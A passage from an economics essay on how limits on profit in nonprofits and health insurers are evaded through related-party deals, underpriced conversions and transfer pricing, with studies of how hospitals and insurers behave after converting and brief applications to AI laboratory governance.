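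Most American nursing homes are for-profit, and their owners could have taken the same money as dividends. They had other reasons to disguise it, because many states base their payments partly on a home's reported costs and the industry uses its low reported profits to argue against minimum staffing rules. The study shows how owners hide profit from regulators but does not measure how often nonprofits do the same.

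Gandhi and Olenski offer only a little evidence about nonprofits. When they looked at nonprofit and publicly owned homes separately from for-profit ones, reported costs rose by about $1,500 per bed for real estate and $1,200 for management, close to the figures for for-profit homes. But few of these homes used related parties, so the estimates are imprecise, and the real estate estimate is compatible with no increase. For-profits made up 70% of the homes that began renting from a related party but only 28% of the comparison group. Perhaps nonprofits do this less because their managers have more scruples or don't own a company that the home could pay.

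Gandhi and Olenski mention accusations that nonprofit hospitals move money to for-profit affiliates that provide parking or laundry. If the hospital owns the affiliate, the profit still belongs to the charity. The money escapes the nondistribution constraint only if an insider owns part of the affiliate or draws an inflated salary from it.

### Colleges that bought themselves from their owners

Insiders who design a nonprofit can take its surplus by selling it assets at an inflated price, as some American colleges show. Suppose the owner of a for-profit college worth $50 million sets up a nonprofit and sells the college to it for $80 million. The nonprofit has no cash, so it promises to pay over time at 6% interest. The former owner then collects $4.8 million a year in interest, plus repayments of the $80 million, all from students' tuition. The owner may also stay on as president and keep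 renting the campus to the college. At a fair price of $50 million, the interest would be $3 million a year, an ordinary payment for an asset the owner had given up. The extra $30 million in the price is future surplus that the owner collects as debt repayments.

Robert Shireman, a former official at the US Department of Education, described real conversions of this kind in *The Covert For-Profit* (2015). The former owners remained influential and continued to collect money from the colleges as lenders, landlords or executives. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, later counted 59 for-profit colleges that converted between January 2011 and August 2020. In about a third of them, former owners or other officials were on both sides of the deal, for example because they had created the nonprofit that bought the college. The auditors treated this as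 a risk that insiders would benefit improperly, but did not conclude that all of them had.

Becoming a nonprofit freed these owners' colleges from the federal limit on how much of a for-profit college's revenue can come from student aid. The nonprofit label may also reassure students who have heard bad things about for-profit colleges. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder accepts less income in return for buyers' trust, but an owner who sells at an inflated price can gain that trust without giving up income. These conversions are few and unusual, since most nonprofit colleges never had an owner to buy out. But they show that a nondistribution constraint can be legally in place from the first day and still have little effect on what an insider receives.

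### The hospital run for its doctors

A nonprofit can also lose its surplus without overpaying anybody. Pauly and Redisch showed how in *The Not-For-Profit Hospital as a Physicians' Cooperative* (1973). Most American doctors then worked for themselves and billed patients separately from the hospital. The paper assumed that these doctors effectively controlled the hospital and ran it to maximize their own incomes.

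Suppose patients will pay up to $10,000 in total to the hospital and surgeon for an operation. The hospital's costs are $6,000. If it charges just enough to cover them, the surgeon can charge $4,000. Now a donor pays for new equipment, and the hospital's costs fall to $5,000. The hospital cuts its bill to $5,000, and the surgeon raises the fee to $5,000. The patient pays the same as before, and the donor's money has gone to the surgeon. The hospital's accounts show no surplus and no payment to any doctor.

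When doctors control a hospital, they affect what it does as well as who gets the money. Suppose ten surgeons share $4 million a year, or $400,000 each. An eleventh would bring in another $200,000 and could earn only $150,000 elsewhere. A hospital that kept the surplus would hire the eleventh. The ten surgeons would refuse, because sharing $4.2 million among eleven would leave each of them with about $382,000. On this model, a nonprofit may treat fewer patients than a profit-seeking hospital.

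Doctors still have a formal role in running nonprofit hospitals. Lewellen and colleagues found that non-executive employees, mostly affiliated physicians, commonly sit on nonprofit boards but never on for-profit ones. This is consistent with Pauly and Redisch's model, but boards might also want doctors for their medical knowledge. The model also fits less well now that hospitals and other large companies have bought many independent practices. Once a hospital employs its doctors, the surplus has to reach them as salary, which is subject to the rules on reasonable pay.

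Most AI researchers are already in that position. A laboratory would come closer to the 1973 hospital if its staff could found companies that used its models at unusually low prices. The staff would profit from those companies, and the low prices would make the laboratory appear to be fulfilling its mission.

### Why a cap on margins can raise costs

A nondistribution constraint bars insiders from receiving any of the surplus. Other limits let owners keep part of it, calculated from the firm's costs or capital, which gives the firm a reason to inflate whichever one is used.

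Public utilities are the classic case, which Averch and Johnson described in 1962. Suppose a regulator allows an electricity company to earn 10% a year on its capital, and the company can raise money at 7%. An extra $100 million power plant earns shareholders $3 million a year, even if customers do not need it. A cap set as a multiple of investment has a similar weakness once investors expect to reach the cap. If the multiple is 100, every extra $1 million that counts as investment raises the cap by $100 million.

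The United States introduced a cap on health insurers' margins in 2011. Insurers selling to individuals and small firms must spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims and improvements in care, and those selling to large employers must spend at least 85%. An insurer that collects $100 in the individual market and spends $79 on claims and care owes its customers a rebate of $1. If it bargained harder with hospitals and brought that spending down to $78, the rebate would rise to $2 and the insurer would keep none of the saving.

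*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) compared insurers whose past spending fell short of the standard with insurers that already met it. The low spenders complied mainly by letting claims rise. An earlier draft estimated the increase at about 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market, though the second figure was imprecise. Premiums hardly changed. *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (American Economic Association, 2019) points out that regulators of electricity companies decide which costs are legitimate, but nobody did this for insurers.

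Lawmakers had hoped the rule would lower premiums, and it did not. But if premiums stayed the same while claims rose, insurers kept less of each premium. They also paid more than $1 billion in rebates for the first year. The cap therefore seems to have passed the payout test, even though much of the money went to hospitals and doctors, or to patients through better coverage. Cicala and colleagues do not assess whether people were better off overall.

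### Insurers that own their suppliers

An insurer can do better than that if it owns clinics. Suppose it collects $100 in premiums and its claims come to $76 at market prices, so that it owes a rebate of $4. If it pays its own clinics $4 more for the same care, its claims rise to $80 and it owes no rebate. Nobody caps the clinics' profits, so the parent company keeps the $4.

The largest insurers have more and more opportunity to do this. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington research institute, studied Medicare Advantage, the private version of the government's health insurance for older people. They found that UnitedHealthcare sent 17% of its spending in the program to related businesses in 2019, more than double the share in 2016.

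The best evidence that a profit cap causes tunneling comes from Medicare's drug insurance, where an 85% spending rule began in 2014. *Profit Regulation and Strategic Transfer Pricing by Vertically Integrated Firms* (Kakani, Yde and colleagues, 2026) compared what the same insurer paid for the same drug at its own pharmacies and at others, before and after the rule. Over the next three years, prices at the insurers' own pharmacies rose 9.5% relative to prices at other pharmacies. The increase was about six times as large among insurers closest to breaching the rule, as one would expect if they were trying to avoid it.

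This added $1.2 billion to drug spending between 2014 and 2016. Parties other than the insurers paid about a quarter of that, mostly the federal government, which pays part of the bill for expensive and low-income patients. Kakani and colleagues estimate that the insurers moved only about 5% of their profits this way. They suggest that the rule rarely constrained insurers in this market, and that insurers could move more profit through doctors' practices, which account for more of health care spending.

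The evidence on doctors' practices is weaker. Arnold and Fulton (2025), in *UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers*, examined UnitedHealthcare's payments to Optum, a network of doctors with the same parent company. According to Healthcare Dive, UnitedHealthcare paid Optum practices 62% more than rival insurers did, but it also paid other practices 38% more than rivals did. Dividing 1.62 by 1.38 gives the study's main result, a premium of about 17% for Optum. The premium was 61% where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of the market.

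UnitedHealth told reporters that the study was "flat-out wrong" and that it pays Optum in line with the market, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). In Brown University School of Public Health's *UnitedHealthcare pays more to its own physician practices than others, study finds* (2025), Arnold says the study does not accuse the company of breaking the law. The study covers a single point in time, so it cannot show that the spending rule caused the difference. UnitedHealthcare might also be trying to pressure independent practices, or paying for something the price data do not capture.

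Common ownership does not always lead to inflated prices. *Most Hospitals With Vertically Integrated MA Plans Charge Similar Prices* (Mackleby and colleagues, 2026) studied hospitals that share an owner with a Medicare Advantage insurer. Between 66% and 73% of them charged that insurer about the same as others. The affiliated insurers paid 5.3% more on average, so a minority of hospitals accounted for most of the difference. An insurer that already spends enough on care has no need to pay its affiliated hospitals more, and might prefer low prices that help it win customers.

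### What a leaked dollar is worth

Defenders of limits on profit can accept nearly all of this evidence and still think the limits do some good, because taking money out indirectly usually has drawbacks. An insider may need lawyers and a second company, may have to share the proceeds, and runs some risk of getting caught. These drawbacks lower the fraction d in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, so the limit still has some effect.

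Suppose a nonprofit's managers can extract surplus, but each dollar of it is worth only 70 cents to them. They could save a dollar by serving cheaper food, but they value the harm to their reputation and conscience at 80 cents. They would not do it, though an owner who valued the harm equally and could keep the whole dollar would. If they all valued the harm at only 50 cents, both the managers and the owner would serve the cheaper food. So a nondistribution constraint that managers can partly evade still prevents some skimping, but it prevents less as they find ways to keep more of each dollar.

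The drug insurers' behavior partly supports this reply. They would have had little reason to raise prices at their own pharmacies if the cap had cost them nothing. Much of the increase came from insurers near the threshold, which suggests that the others did not find it worth the trouble. But the small amount they moved is weak evidence of how well a cap would hold if it took away a large share of profits.

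The nursing home evidence suggests the opposite. People who sued a home could not easily reach money held in its owners' related company, so a dollar there was sometimes worth more to the owners than a dollar in the home. In effect, d was above 1. Using national data, Gandhi and Olenski found that malpractice costs fell by 32.4% after homes began renting from a related party, saving a typical home about $25,885 a year. A nonprofit's managers would have to weigh this advantage against the legal risk of diverting a charity's money, which for-profit owners did not face.

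The value of d also differs among the people a limit is meant to restrain. It may be close to 1 for a leading AI researcher on a very high but lawful salary. Outside investors who do no work for the laboratory and sell it nothing have no such route, so a cap should restrain them much better. An investor that also supplies the laboratory's computing is in between. Suppose it has reached a ceiling of $1 billion and charges $250 million a year for computing worth $200 million. It then receives $50 million a year above its cap, all of which would otherwise have gone to the nonprofit. Anyone checking whether the cap works would need to see the computing contract as well as the record of payments to investors.

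## The case that the limit lasts only until it becomes expensive

Inflated rents and salaries leave the limit on profit in place, so insiders have to keep taking the money year after year, and somebody may notice. Under the third view, they eventually find it easier to remove the limit. They lose more by keeping it as the organization becomes more valuable, and they usually have the power to propose a change. A conversion, in which the nonprofit or its business becomes a for-profit company, can give them many years of surplus at once.

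American law does not let them simply keep the business. In most states the charity must receive fair value for what it gives up, and the money then goes to a foundation or another nonprofit with similar aims. A great deal therefore depends on the price. Suppose a charity's managers obtain a valuation of $300 million for a business worth $1 billion, and buy it for that amount. The sale moves $700 million of value from the charity to the managers. Nobody has received a dividend or an excessive salary, so the sale does not breach the rule on yearly payouts. It does breach the duty to pay fair value, but a regulator who accepts the valuation will not detect the breach.

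In the same example, converting becomes worthwhile for the managers only once the business is valuable enough. Suppose they can always buy it at 30% of its true value, and converting costs them $20 million in legal fees, lobbying and bad publicity. When the business is worth $10 million, they would gain $7 million from the purchase, which is less than the cost of converting. At $1 billion, they would gain $700 million. If they had to pay full price, they would gain nothing from the purchase at any size, though they might still want the higher salaries that for-profit companies pay.

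American health insurers converted in large numbers between the 1980s and the early 2000s, often in public disputes over the price.

### Health maintenance organizations in California

A health maintenance organization (HMO) provides care through its own network of doctors for a fixed fee. Many began as nonprofits, partly because a 1973 federal law offered grants only to nonprofit HMOs. By the mid-1980s almost every state allowed HMOs to operate for profit. The Los Angeles Times, in *Aches and Pains for HMOs*, counted about 25 conversions since 1980, 17 of them in California. The buyers there were typically the HMO's own managers, who had a conflict of interest because they wanted to pay a low price but had a duty to get the nonprofit a high one.

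Inland Health Plan, in San Bernardino, is the most extreme case. When it converted in 1985, it valued itself at $165,000, based on an accounting firm's estimate. Doctors who sued over the deal said the plan had annual revenue of $18 million and a net worth of $2.6 million. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated HMOs, made it raise its payment to charity to $562,000. According to the lawsuit, managers and other investors then bought the stock for $15,000. They sold the company the next year for $37.5 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Critics Oppose Health Net's For-Profit Plan*.

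An outside offer made at the time of the sale is better evidence of what charity lost in these deals than the company's value a year or two later, which critics liked to use. The later value tends to exaggerate the loss, because HMOs were growing quickly and a company that sells shares to the public also takes in new money. When the managers of FHP, a larger HMO, were buying it in 1985, a rival called Maxicare offered $50 million. The managers paid $38.6 million, and a judge ruled that the law required neither a separate buyer nor competitive bids. Compared with Maxicare's offer, charity lost about $11 million, or 23% of what it could have had. Using FHP's stock market value less than a year later, $150 million, would put the loss at nearly three-quarters.

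A state official defended the deal by saying that FHP's directors would have canceled the conversion if the state had insisted on Maxicare, leaving charity with nothing. That isn't quite right, because the nonprofit would still have owned a valuable HMO, but he was right that the managers could block a sale to anyone but themselves. A lawyer who had worked on several conversions, including FHP's, told the Los Angeles Times that financial disaster had forced most of the California ones. The well-known bargains may therefore be unrepresentative, since a failing HMO could be worth very little.

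Health Net's conversion went better for charity. Its managers first valued it at $104 million, according to a 1996 American Prospect essay by a co-director of the west coast office of Consumers Union, which had campaigned against the deal. The Department of Corporations rejected that figure, and competitors offered as much as $300 million. Health Net turned them all down, but by the time it converted in 1992, it had agreed to give a new foundation $300 million and 80% of the new company's stock.

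Thirty-three executives bought the other 20% for $1.5 million, which valued all the stock at only $7.5 million. Four years later, their shares were worth about $315 million, and the foundation's assets had grown to between $800 million and $900 million because it also owned stock. If the charity in the earlier example had taken 80% of the stock instead of a fixed $300 million, its stake would have been worth $800 million, however low the valuation was.

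### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross plans were nonprofit insurers that hospitals helped found, mostly in the 1930s. They received tax breaks and were expected to cover people whom other insurers turned away. Blue Cross of California tried to enter the for-profit business without admitting that it was converting. It moved about 90% of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and kept 80% of the subsidiary's stock. It argued that it owed nothing to a foundation because the nonprofit still existed. The Department of Corporations approved the plan in December 1992.

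WellPoint sold 19.6% of its stock to the public the next month for $517 million. At that price, Blue Cross's remaining stake was worth about $2.1 billion. Yet in 1993, under pressure from Phil Isenberg, a state legislator, Blue Cross promised charity only $100 million over 20 years. At 8% interest, 20 yearly payments of $5 million had a present value of about $49 million. The rest still belonged to the nonprofit, but the insiders controlled it and could use it to finance the for-profit business.

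Gary Mendoza, a new corporations commissioner, reopened the matter in August 1993. The following spring he asked for at least 40% of the stock. The company offered 12 million shares worth $363 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Blue Cross Offers Part of WellPoint* (1994). In September it offered all the nonprofit's assets, but to a foundation that its own directors would run and that could spend money on election campaigns. Consumers Union, doctors, nurses and labor unions kept up the pressure. The final settlement, completed in 1996, gave about $3.2 billion to two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

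Even then, former Blue Cross directors kept some influence. They held most of the seats on the California HealthCare Foundation's board, and the foundation gave one of its first grants to the HMO industry's trade association, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group.

The law favored Mendoza, but Governing's *Stinging the Blues* attributes much of the result to political mistakes by the company, which had insulted a leading legislator and annoyed the governor. A more tactful company might have kept a good part of the money. Paying in full did WellPoint no obvious harm, since its stock price had tripled by the time the article appeared.

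### CareFirst

CareFirst, which owned the Blue Cross plans of Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia, agreed in November 2001 to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion. A low price would benefit WellPoint's shareholders rather than CareFirst's managers, who stood to gain from bonuses instead. The original deal promised top executives $33 million for completing it, according to California Healthline's *Maryland Legislators OK 'Strict Conditions' for Carefirst/WellPoint Deal*. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, later found that they would have made $119 million from the merger, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003).

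Maryland's legislature responded in 2002 by requiring an all-cash price and banning bonuses for closing the deal. The companies raised the price to $1.37 billion and replaced the bonuses with payments for staying on. Larsen refused the conversion anyway in March 2003.

His report for the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) describes how an auction can fail to produce a good price. CareFirst's board did not get a valuation before inviting bids from WellPoint and Trigon, a for-profit insurer in Virginia. Trigon first bid $1.3 billion, and WellPoint bid less. CareFirst guided WellPoint up to $1.3 billion but never asked Trigon to go higher, although Larsen concluded that Trigon would have. With the bids tied, negotiations turned to bonuses, employee benefits and what job CareFirst's chief executive would have.

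Trigon objected to the bonuses and would not put CareFirst's chief executive in charge of the combined company. WellPoint also disliked the bonuses but agreed to pay them because it believed it could not buy CareFirst otherwise. Larsen called the bonuses a "ransom." The investment bank that told the board the price was fair also had a conflict of interest, because its $13 million fee depended largely on reaching that conclusion.

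Larsen's own advisers, from the investment firm Blackstone, put the minimum fair value at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion. The final offer was at least 6% to 17% below that, a much smaller discount than Inland Health's managers obtained. But on a business this large, even a 6% discount meant charity lost $80 million. Managers who expect large bonuses from a sale have reason to accept a price that costs the charity far more than they receive.

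WellPoint did not appeal. Maryland barred CareFirst from converting for five years and replaced its board, so the legal limit remained in place. But Larsen found that CareFirst had already adopted profit targets and withdrawn an HMO plan, leaving several thousand former members to the state's program for high-risk patients. Refusing the conversion prevented shareholders from owning the company, but could not by itself make its managers return to the old mission.

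| Organization | First valuation or offer | Outcome | Who forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland Health Plan | $165,000 | $562,000 to charity | Department of Corporations |
| Health Net | $104 million | $300 million and 80% of the stock | Department of Corporations, rival bidders and Consumers Union |
| Blue Cross of California | $100 million over 20 years | About $3.2 billion to two foundations | Mendoza, with legislators and campaigners |
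| CareFirst | $1.3 billion | Offer raised to $1.37 billion, then refused | Maryland's legislature and Larsen |

### How often limits give way

Some insurers tried to change the law before converting. North Carolina's Blue Cross plan hired a former aide to the governor as its chief lobbyist, and he got the legislature to consider a bill that would have let the plan convert without paying anything back. Public health groups held up the bill, and the legislature eventually required payment of the plan's full value. Georgia passed a law in 1995 that helped its Blue Cross plan argue that it owed the public nothing. Consumer groups sued and won a settlement that Governing put at about $70 million. Insurers probably would not go to this trouble over a limit that cost them little.

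Still, many limits lasted after they became expensive. Kaiser, the largest HMO of its type in the country, stayed nonprofit even though its chairman's salary was $803,000 when the head of Health Net's parent company received $8.8 million. The national Blue Cross association began allowing for-profit members in 1994, and there were 63 plans two years later. Beaulieu (2004), in *An Economic Analysis of Health Plan Conversions*, counted only fourteen that had converted.

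Not all the plans that converted were especially valuable, either. Larsen's consultants found at least four that regulators regarded as failing. Those plans' insiders may have wanted to rescue the business more than to take its surplus. So the third view explains why valuable nonprofits come under pressure to convert, but it doesn't predict well which ones will.

### When converting serves the mission

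A conversion that enriches someone may still leave the charity's beneficiaries better off. A nonprofit that cannot raise enough money may do little for them, while a foundation that received a fair price in the conversion could do more. Beaulieu suggests working out what the nonprofit currently does for the public and whether a foundation could do it more cheaply, or do more with the proceeds. She also distinguishes new value, such as better products or less waste, from money that merely moves from patients and doctors to shareholders.

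On some figures, the case for converting CareFirst was quite good. Schramm, who opposed a sale in *Blue Cross Conversion* (2001), found that Maryland excused its Blue Cross plan from about $13 million in premium tax in 2000. The plan also received a discount from hospitals for covering people who were hard to insure, and Schramm calculated that the discount exceeded the cost of covering them by $31 million. Together, these came to $44 million a year in public support for a company that no longer wanted to be the insurer of last resort. Larsen's consultants estimated that a foundation with $1 billion could spend $40 million to $47 million a year. With federal matching money, $40 million could extend public insurance to 17,000 to 32,000 more adults.

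But the same consultants found that such foundations rarely pay for insurance and mostly make small grants to clinics and similar services. Larsen also worried that Maryland might have to spend the money on customers whom WellPoint dropped. In that case, the proceeds from selling the insurer would go toward replacing services it used to provide. Hall and Conover (2003) found no serious statewide harm from earlier Blue Cross conversions, which makes this fear less compelling, but they warned against using one state's experience to predict another's.

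CareFirst's complaint that it was short of capital was weaker. Beaulieu found that the shortage came largely from CareFirst's wish to buy other insurers, and Larsen's experts thought the company could pay for its other needs. The argument would be much stronger for a failing plan, or for an organization whose mission itself required enormous spending.

Defenders of conversion can also point out that regulators often secured a higher price. Missouri let its St. Louis Blue Cross plan move about 80% of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, then recovered stock later worth about $400 million for a foundation. By 2001, health care conversions had created 139 foundations with a combined $15.3 billion, according to a survey cited by City Limits. But nobody knows what the total would have been at fair prices. Nevada received only $1.5 million because its regulators had not valued the state's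 plan before a Colorado plan took it over.

### Telling a fair sale from an expropriation

The price is more trustworthy when the people who want the deal don't choose the valuer or decide whether the valuer gets paid. The valuer also has to value the whole business. Some regulators counted only an HMO's tangible property, leaving out its name, its list of subscribers and its contracts with doctors, which may be worth far more.

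The charity should also be paid for control. A share's market price is what investors pay for a small stake with almost no say in the company. A buyer of the whole company can replace its managers or merge it with another, and will usually pay extra for that power. When Blackstone valued CareFirst from the share prices of similar insurers, it added 20% to 30% for control. At that rate, a buyer might owe $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion for a charity's business valued at $1 billion from share prices. A nonprofit that keeps some shares and some control, as OpenAI's did in the 2025 recapitalization, would need compensation for whatever control it gave up.

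Insiders should not choose the buyer, especially if they are bidding themselves or negotiating for jobs. The highest bid is not always best for the mission. Health Net's managers argued that the larger offers would load the company with debt and reduce the quality of its service. A board could reasonably take less money for that reason, but it should estimate how much the better service is worth and get the buyer's promise to provide it in writing. CareFirst's board never put a value on the concessions it wanted from bidders.

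An open auction can help, unless the first bidder has already deterred others. Anthem, a for-profit insurer, first offered $100 million for Colorado's Blue Cross plan, then raised its offer to $155 million to match a competitor. But the plan had already agreed to pay Anthem large fees if the plan withdrew from their deal, which discouraged other buyers from bidding.

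## How hospitals and insurers behave once the limit is lifted

A charity can get a fair price for its business and still leave its patients or policyholders worse off if the new owners raise prices or turn away people who are expensive to treat. Enough American hospitals and insurers have converted to for-profit ownership for researchers to measure whether this happens, and these studies are the best available evidence on the conduct test.

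### Why researchers study conversions

Studies comparing for-profit and nonprofit hospitals have mixed results. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. An older review of 15 studies found death rates 2% higher at investor-owned hospitals, according to *Deaths Rates are Higher at Investor-Owned Hospitals* by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. But in *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, heart attack patients were slightly less likely to die during their first stay at a for-profit hospital (6.26%, against 6.53% at nonprofits). Their treatment also cost about $4,300 less, but they were more likely to be readmitted within 30 days.

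The for-profit hospitals in the nursing study were less likely to be large, rural or major teaching hospitals, and any of these differences could affect staffing or deaths regardless of legal form.

A conversion is more informative because the same organization, usually in the same place, operates first with the limit on profit and then without it. Researchers mostly use difference-in-differences, the method Gandhi and Olenski applied to nursing homes. If profit margins rose by 3 percentage points at hospitals that converted and by 1 point over the same years at similar hospitals that did not, researchers would attribute the other 2 points to converting.

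The main threat to this method is that organizations choose when to convert. A hospital that sells itself after three bad years might have recovered anyway, and researchers using this method would credit the recovery to its new owners. According to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, some measures of quality fell after nursing homes became for-profit. Homes that became nonprofits generally improved, but they had started improving before they converted. Researchers therefore check whether organizations that converted and those that didn't were changing in the same way before the conversions. Some also study organizations that tried to convert and failed.

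### Nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit

Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* Death rates, other measures of quality, and the proportion of patients who were poor or from minorities did not change detectably. In Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha calls legal status "a distraction" for anyone trying to improve hospital care.

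The data do not fully support that conclusion. Because the study covered patients on Medicare, which sets the prices it pays, it could not show whether the hospitals charged other patients more. It also had no reliable measure of charity care. The additional profit did not seem to come from Medicare. Joynt and colleagues suggest that the hospitals either cut costs or got better payments from private insurers, which privately insured people would eventually have paid for. The converting hospitals also started with lower margins, so part of the gain may have been an ordinary recovery.

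A hospital that stops treating poor patients may send them to its neighbors, so its own records can miss some of the harm. Hadley, Gray and Collins (2001) looked for this effect in *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions on Hospitals*. They compared 105 nonprofit hospitals that became for-profit between 1985 and 1994 with 278 that stayed nonprofit but were likely to convert, according to a statistical model. They also examined other hospitals within ten miles of those in each group.

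Hadley and colleagues found almost no differences between converted hospitals and others from 1993 to 1996, either in the hospitals' own services or in the burden on their neighbors. The exception was births, which rose about 8% more at the neighbors of converted hospitals. The converted hospitals may have been shedding maternity patients, but one positive result among so many comparisons could easily be due to chance.

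In their figures, hospitals that converted had slower growth than the comparison hospitals in admissions under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, but converting probably did not cause the gap. It was already about 10 percentage points a year in the three years before conversion, and it was about 11 points a year in the five years after. Without the earlier figures, the gap would look like a serious retreat from treating the poor after conversion.

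The study's comparison group is a weakness. About 72% of the converting hospitals had an emergency department, but only 32% of the comparison hospitals did. Uninsured patients often arrive through emergency departments, so the comparison hospitals may be a low benchmark for charity care.

Studies of conversions in the 1990s had more worrying results, generally linking them to higher death rates as well as higher margins. Joynt and colleagues point out that those conversions happened before Medicare and others began publishing measures of hospital quality. If publication explains the improvement since then, that fits Hansmann's theory quite well, because a limit on profit should matter less once outsiders can see how good a hospital's care is.

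### Blue Cross plans with many customers and few rivals

The clearest evidence that conversion changes conduct comes from health insurance. Dafny (2019), in *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?*, studied Blue Cross conversions in 28 local markets across 11 states. An earlier version of the study found no significant effect on average premiums, but premiums rose where the converting plan had a large market share.

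That earlier version, written by Dafny and Subramaniam Ramanarayanan and quoted in The Incidental Economist, found an increase of about 13% where the plan's market share was above the average of 20%, and roughly zero where it was below. The appendix to Dafny's final paper uses a wider group of states for comparison and reports that premiums in the high-share markets rose by 18 points on an index that averaged 190, or nearly 10%. The increase grew from about 10 points one year after conversion to 23 points from the third year on.

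To see why market share would matter, suppose an insurer spends $450 a month on each member and is deciding whether to charge $500 or $560.

| Monthly premium | Members, few rivals | Monthly profit, few rivals | Members, many rivals | Monthly profit, many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100,000 | $5.0 million | 100,000 | $5.0 million |
| $560 | 80,000 | $8.8 million | 20,000 | $2.2 million |

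With few rivals, a for-profit insurer would charge $560. A nonprofit's managers could not keep the extra $3.8 million, so they might prefer to insure another 20,000 people. With many rivals, both would charge $500, and converting would not change the price. PNHP's *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?* reproduces Dafny's conclusions that the results fit models in which nonprofits put enrollment ahead of profit, and that the two kinds of insurer charge similar prices when both are small.

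Rival insurers in the high-share markets also raised their premiums, by about 10% compared with 15% at the converted plans, though they had not changed their legal form. Presumably they could charge more because their largest competitor was doing so, which would mean the nonprofit had been holding down prices for other insurers' customers. The rivals' increases also make better service a less likely explanation for the higher premiums, since the rivals would have had to improve at the same time. Dafny looked for signs of better quality in employees' choice of plans and found none.

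It is less clear that lifting a nondistribution constraint caused the increase. Some of the plans had been mutual companies, owned by their policyholders, before they became shareholder companies. Dafny estimated the effect of each type of conversion separately and found that premiums rose by about 12 points after mutuals became for-profit. They did not rise after nonprofits became mutuals or converted directly to for-profit companies, though these estimates are imprecise. A mutual that raises its premiums is charging its own owners, so part of the increase may have come from ending customer ownership. Ellman thought that ownership was the real protection for this kind of customer.

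Hall and Conover had reached a milder conclusion in a survey published in December 2003. They found little evidence that converted plans had raised premiums faster than medical costs were rising, or had become much stricter about whom they insured. The most visible change was that converted plans bargained harder with doctors and hospitals. But the conversions in all 11 of Dafny's states took effect between 2001 and 2003, so the survey could hardly have detected a premium increase that took three years to develop. Hall and Conover also looked for harm across whole states, and a statewide measure would hide a large increase in a few cities.

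### Who gets insured after a conversion

In *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, Lieber (2017) estimated that five years after a Blue Cross conversion, the share of working-age adults with insurance was 1.4 percentage points higher than it would have been without the conversion. Critics of the conversions had expected coverage to fall.

That estimate relies on the strong assumption that coverage in the converting states, which had been falling relative to other states, would have kept falling without the conversions. States where regulators blocked a conversion provide a check on this assumption. Maryland, for example, rejected CareFirst's conversion because of the price and the executives' bonuses, which had little to do with how many people were insured. If insurers had simply chosen to convert where coverage was about to recover, coverage should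 also have recovered in the states that blocked them, but Lieber found no sign that it did.

However, only healthy people without disabilities gained coverage, and only in markets where insurers could charge sicker people more. Lieber takes this as evidence that the plans had insured more high-risk people while they were nonprofits. Dafny's results are consistent with this interpretation. After a conversion, rival insurers spent about 3 percentage points more of their premiums on medical care, as they would if the converted plan's sicker customers were moving to them. The share of people on Medicaid also rose by about 1 percentage point.

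So conversion may have helped a healthy 30-year-old buy a cheap policy while making insurance harder to get for someone with diabetes. This would appear as an improvement in average coverage, but Blue Cross plans had received their tax breaks for insuring people like the one with diabetes.

### Government hospitals under private control

In *The Impact of Privatization*, Duggan, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied 258 hospitals that passed from state or local government control to private operators between 2000 and 2018. They estimate that by the end of the period, these privatizations were causing about 920 additional deaths and saving local governments $694 million each year. That is between three and four additional deaths per hospital each year, and about $750,000 saved for each additional death.

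Before the change, the hospitals had been running losses of about 4% of revenue. In the first version of the study, which did not yet include deaths, revenue per patient rose by about 6% after the change. Staff per patient fell by 8%, though the number of nurses per patient did not change detectably. Medicaid admissions fell by nearly 15%, while Medicare admissions, which pay better, fell by only about 5%, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

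Market power mattered here too. Where a few hospitals dominated, Medicaid admissions fell by 12% across the whole market, more than the privatized hospitals alone could account for. Their competitors must also have admitted fewer Medicaid patients, much as rival insurers followed Blue Cross in raising premiums. Less concentrated areas saw no overall decline. Duggan and colleagues could not rule out that some of the lost admissions had been unnecessary, but there is no obvious reason why unnecessary admissions would disappear only where hospitals had few competitors.

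These results do not measure what happens when an organization loses its nondistribution constraint. The hospitals began as government property, with elected officials overseeing them and taxpayers covering their losses. For-profit operators took over in only 28% of cases, and nonprofits took over in the rest. In nearly 60% of cases, the government kept the building and hired a private organization to run the hospital.

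The lesson depends on which operators caused the harm, and the overall averages don't show which did. The constraint gave Medicaid patients little protection if nonprofit operators turned them away as readily as for-profit ones did, but it was valuable if the for-profit minority was responsible for most of the decline.

Research from other countries has the same limitation. Goodair and Reeves' *The effect of health-care privatisation on the quality of care* (2024) reviewed studies from eight countries, including England, Germany and Sweden. According to Medical Xpress' *New study links hospital privatization to worse patient care* (2024), the review concluded that outsourcing to private companies does not seem to make care both better and cheaper. That is a reason to be careful about privatization, but it is weak evidence about what happens when nonprofits become for-profit.

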